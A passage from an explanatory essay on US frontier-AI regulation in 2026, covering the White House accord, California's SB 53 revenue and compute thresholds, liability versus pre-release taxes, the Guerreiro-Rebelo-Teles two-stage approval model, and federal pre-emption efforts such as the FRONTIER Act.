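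The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 includes audits but no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Careful and careless companies could both sign it, as they could the White House commitments of 2023.

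The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly claims to meet its terms while ignoring them, the FTC could treat that claim as deceptive. But a company could avoid this risk by saying as little as possible about what it does.

### Companies below the thresholds

If a boom draws in careless newcomers, laws that cover only large companies will miss some of them. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that launches its first product in January and earns $5 billion that year could avoid those duties until the next January. A company can also raise a lot of money long before its revenue reaches the threshold, as Safe Superintelligence has.

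Under SB 53, smaller companies that train a model above 10^26 operations must still publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But its civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the act provides no fine for a small one that breaks these rules.

The computing threshold leaves out more companies. A common estimate of training computation is

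operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × units of training text

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. A company that uses little computing power to adapt another developer's released model would probably not count as a frontier developer in California either, because the definition depends on the computing power the company itself used.

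California's legislature chose this gap. It wrote in SB 53 that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that their models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and require new legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds. The EU has more flexibility because it has no revenue threshold for these duties and can designate a model below its computing threshold as subject to them.

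### Liability and taxes

A government could also let developers choose their own safeguards and charge them for any harm they cause. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, and legal liability can work in a similar way. In principle, such a charge separates careful developers from careless ones as well as the fair insurance premiums did, because at the failure rates used in that example, a careless developer should expect to pay ten times as much as a careful one.

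In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain why such charges can fail when developers and the public disagree about the danger. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first. The developer is more optimistic than the public about harm to outsiders, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs.

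Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a system. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of $5 billion in harm, an expected loss of $500 million. The developer thinks the chance is 1%, so it expects to pay $50 million in compensation and releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, society's average net loss is $200 million.

If the regulator multiplied the charge by ten, to $50 billion, a developer that shared the regulator's view would expect to pay $5 billion for $500 million of expected harm, and might abandon a useful product. The right charge depends on what each developer believes, and an optimistic developer won't admit that it needs a higher one.

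A tax paid before release avoids part of this problem because the regulator can base the tax on its own estimate. In the example, a $500 million tax would stop the release whatever the developer believed. But this kind of tax can lead a developer to test its system on too many members of the public. The developer expects the results to reassure everyone and lower its tax, so it values the test more than society does.

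Guerreiro and his co-authors propose approval in two stages. The regulator first either approves the system or requires a test and sets the number of users. After the test, it permits full release or withdraws the system. In the model, the chance that a test produces useful information is

π = (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*

Here *μ* is the number of test users, *κ* is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and *α* measures how quickly the chance of learning something falls as the number of users shrinks. If *α* is 0.5, a test with a quarter of *κ* users has a 50% chance of being informative. Financial regulators already run controlled trials of this kind. Britain's program began in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

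Unlike a law against lying, the proposal can deal with developers that sincerely underestimate the danger. But the model has only one developer and assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. A regulator can't withdraw a system whose weights people have already downloaded. Approval before release would also come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

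Limited liability weakens charges for harm, as it does indemnities. Suppose a start-up with $200 million accepts that its system has a 10% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. It expects to lose at most $20 million, because the rest of the loss falls on the victims. An established developer with $10 billion and the same risk would expect to lose the full $500 million. Liability therefore deters small, risky entrants least, and size thresholds tend to leave out the same companies.

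Governments can reduce this problem by requiring insurance or a deposit before a company starts, as the United States does for nuclear operators. An insurer would then have a reason to check a start-up with little to lose, at least for losses up to the policy's limit.

### Whether regulation protects incumbents

A common objection to all these laws is that they protect established developers from competition, because small companies can't afford the lawyers and auditors that large ones can. Schruers argued that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses and lead some to withdraw from a state.

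The earlier entry example shows when this objection is strong. A careless company entered once the prize reached $500 million, while a careful one needed $850 million because it spent $35 million more on care. If a law makes everyone spend that $35 million, the careless company also needs $850 million, which removes its advantage and leaves the careful company no worse off. But if the law also requires $5 million of paperwork, both need $900 million, so a careful entrant stays out at a prize of $870 million. The extra $5 million would matter little to an established developer with billions in revenue.

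The objection that regulation protects incumbents is much stronger against paperwork than against requirements to take care. Some protection may be desirable if it keeps out companies that would have profited by endangering other people. But regulators can't be sure that a rule excludes only careless companies, and less competition could also mean higher prices and fewer new ideas.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it exempts small companies from most duties. This largely answers the complaint about cost, but it also exempts careless entrants. A better compromise might be to keep reporting simple for small companies while holding any company to strict safety standards once its model has a dangerous capability. But somebody would have to test for that capability first, and the cost of testing would burden small companies most.

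There is little direct evidence of how much these laws would cost small developers. Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is weak evidence of what it costs a start-up to follow SB 53.

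### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one, which is called pre-emption, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the federal attempts so far. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that some of those laws conflict with federal rules. Neither measure is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force.

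Federal pressure can still weaken state laws without overriding them. Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

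The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If the federal rules in those areas were weak, states could not add stronger ones.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. This federal minimum would stop developers from seeking out the most lenient state, while letting California or New York demand more. But courts would probably have to decide which of two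 laws is stricter if, for example, one had larger fines and the other required better audits.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill will normally still need Trump's signature. At the 1 December panel with Schruers, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, did not expect one in that time either.
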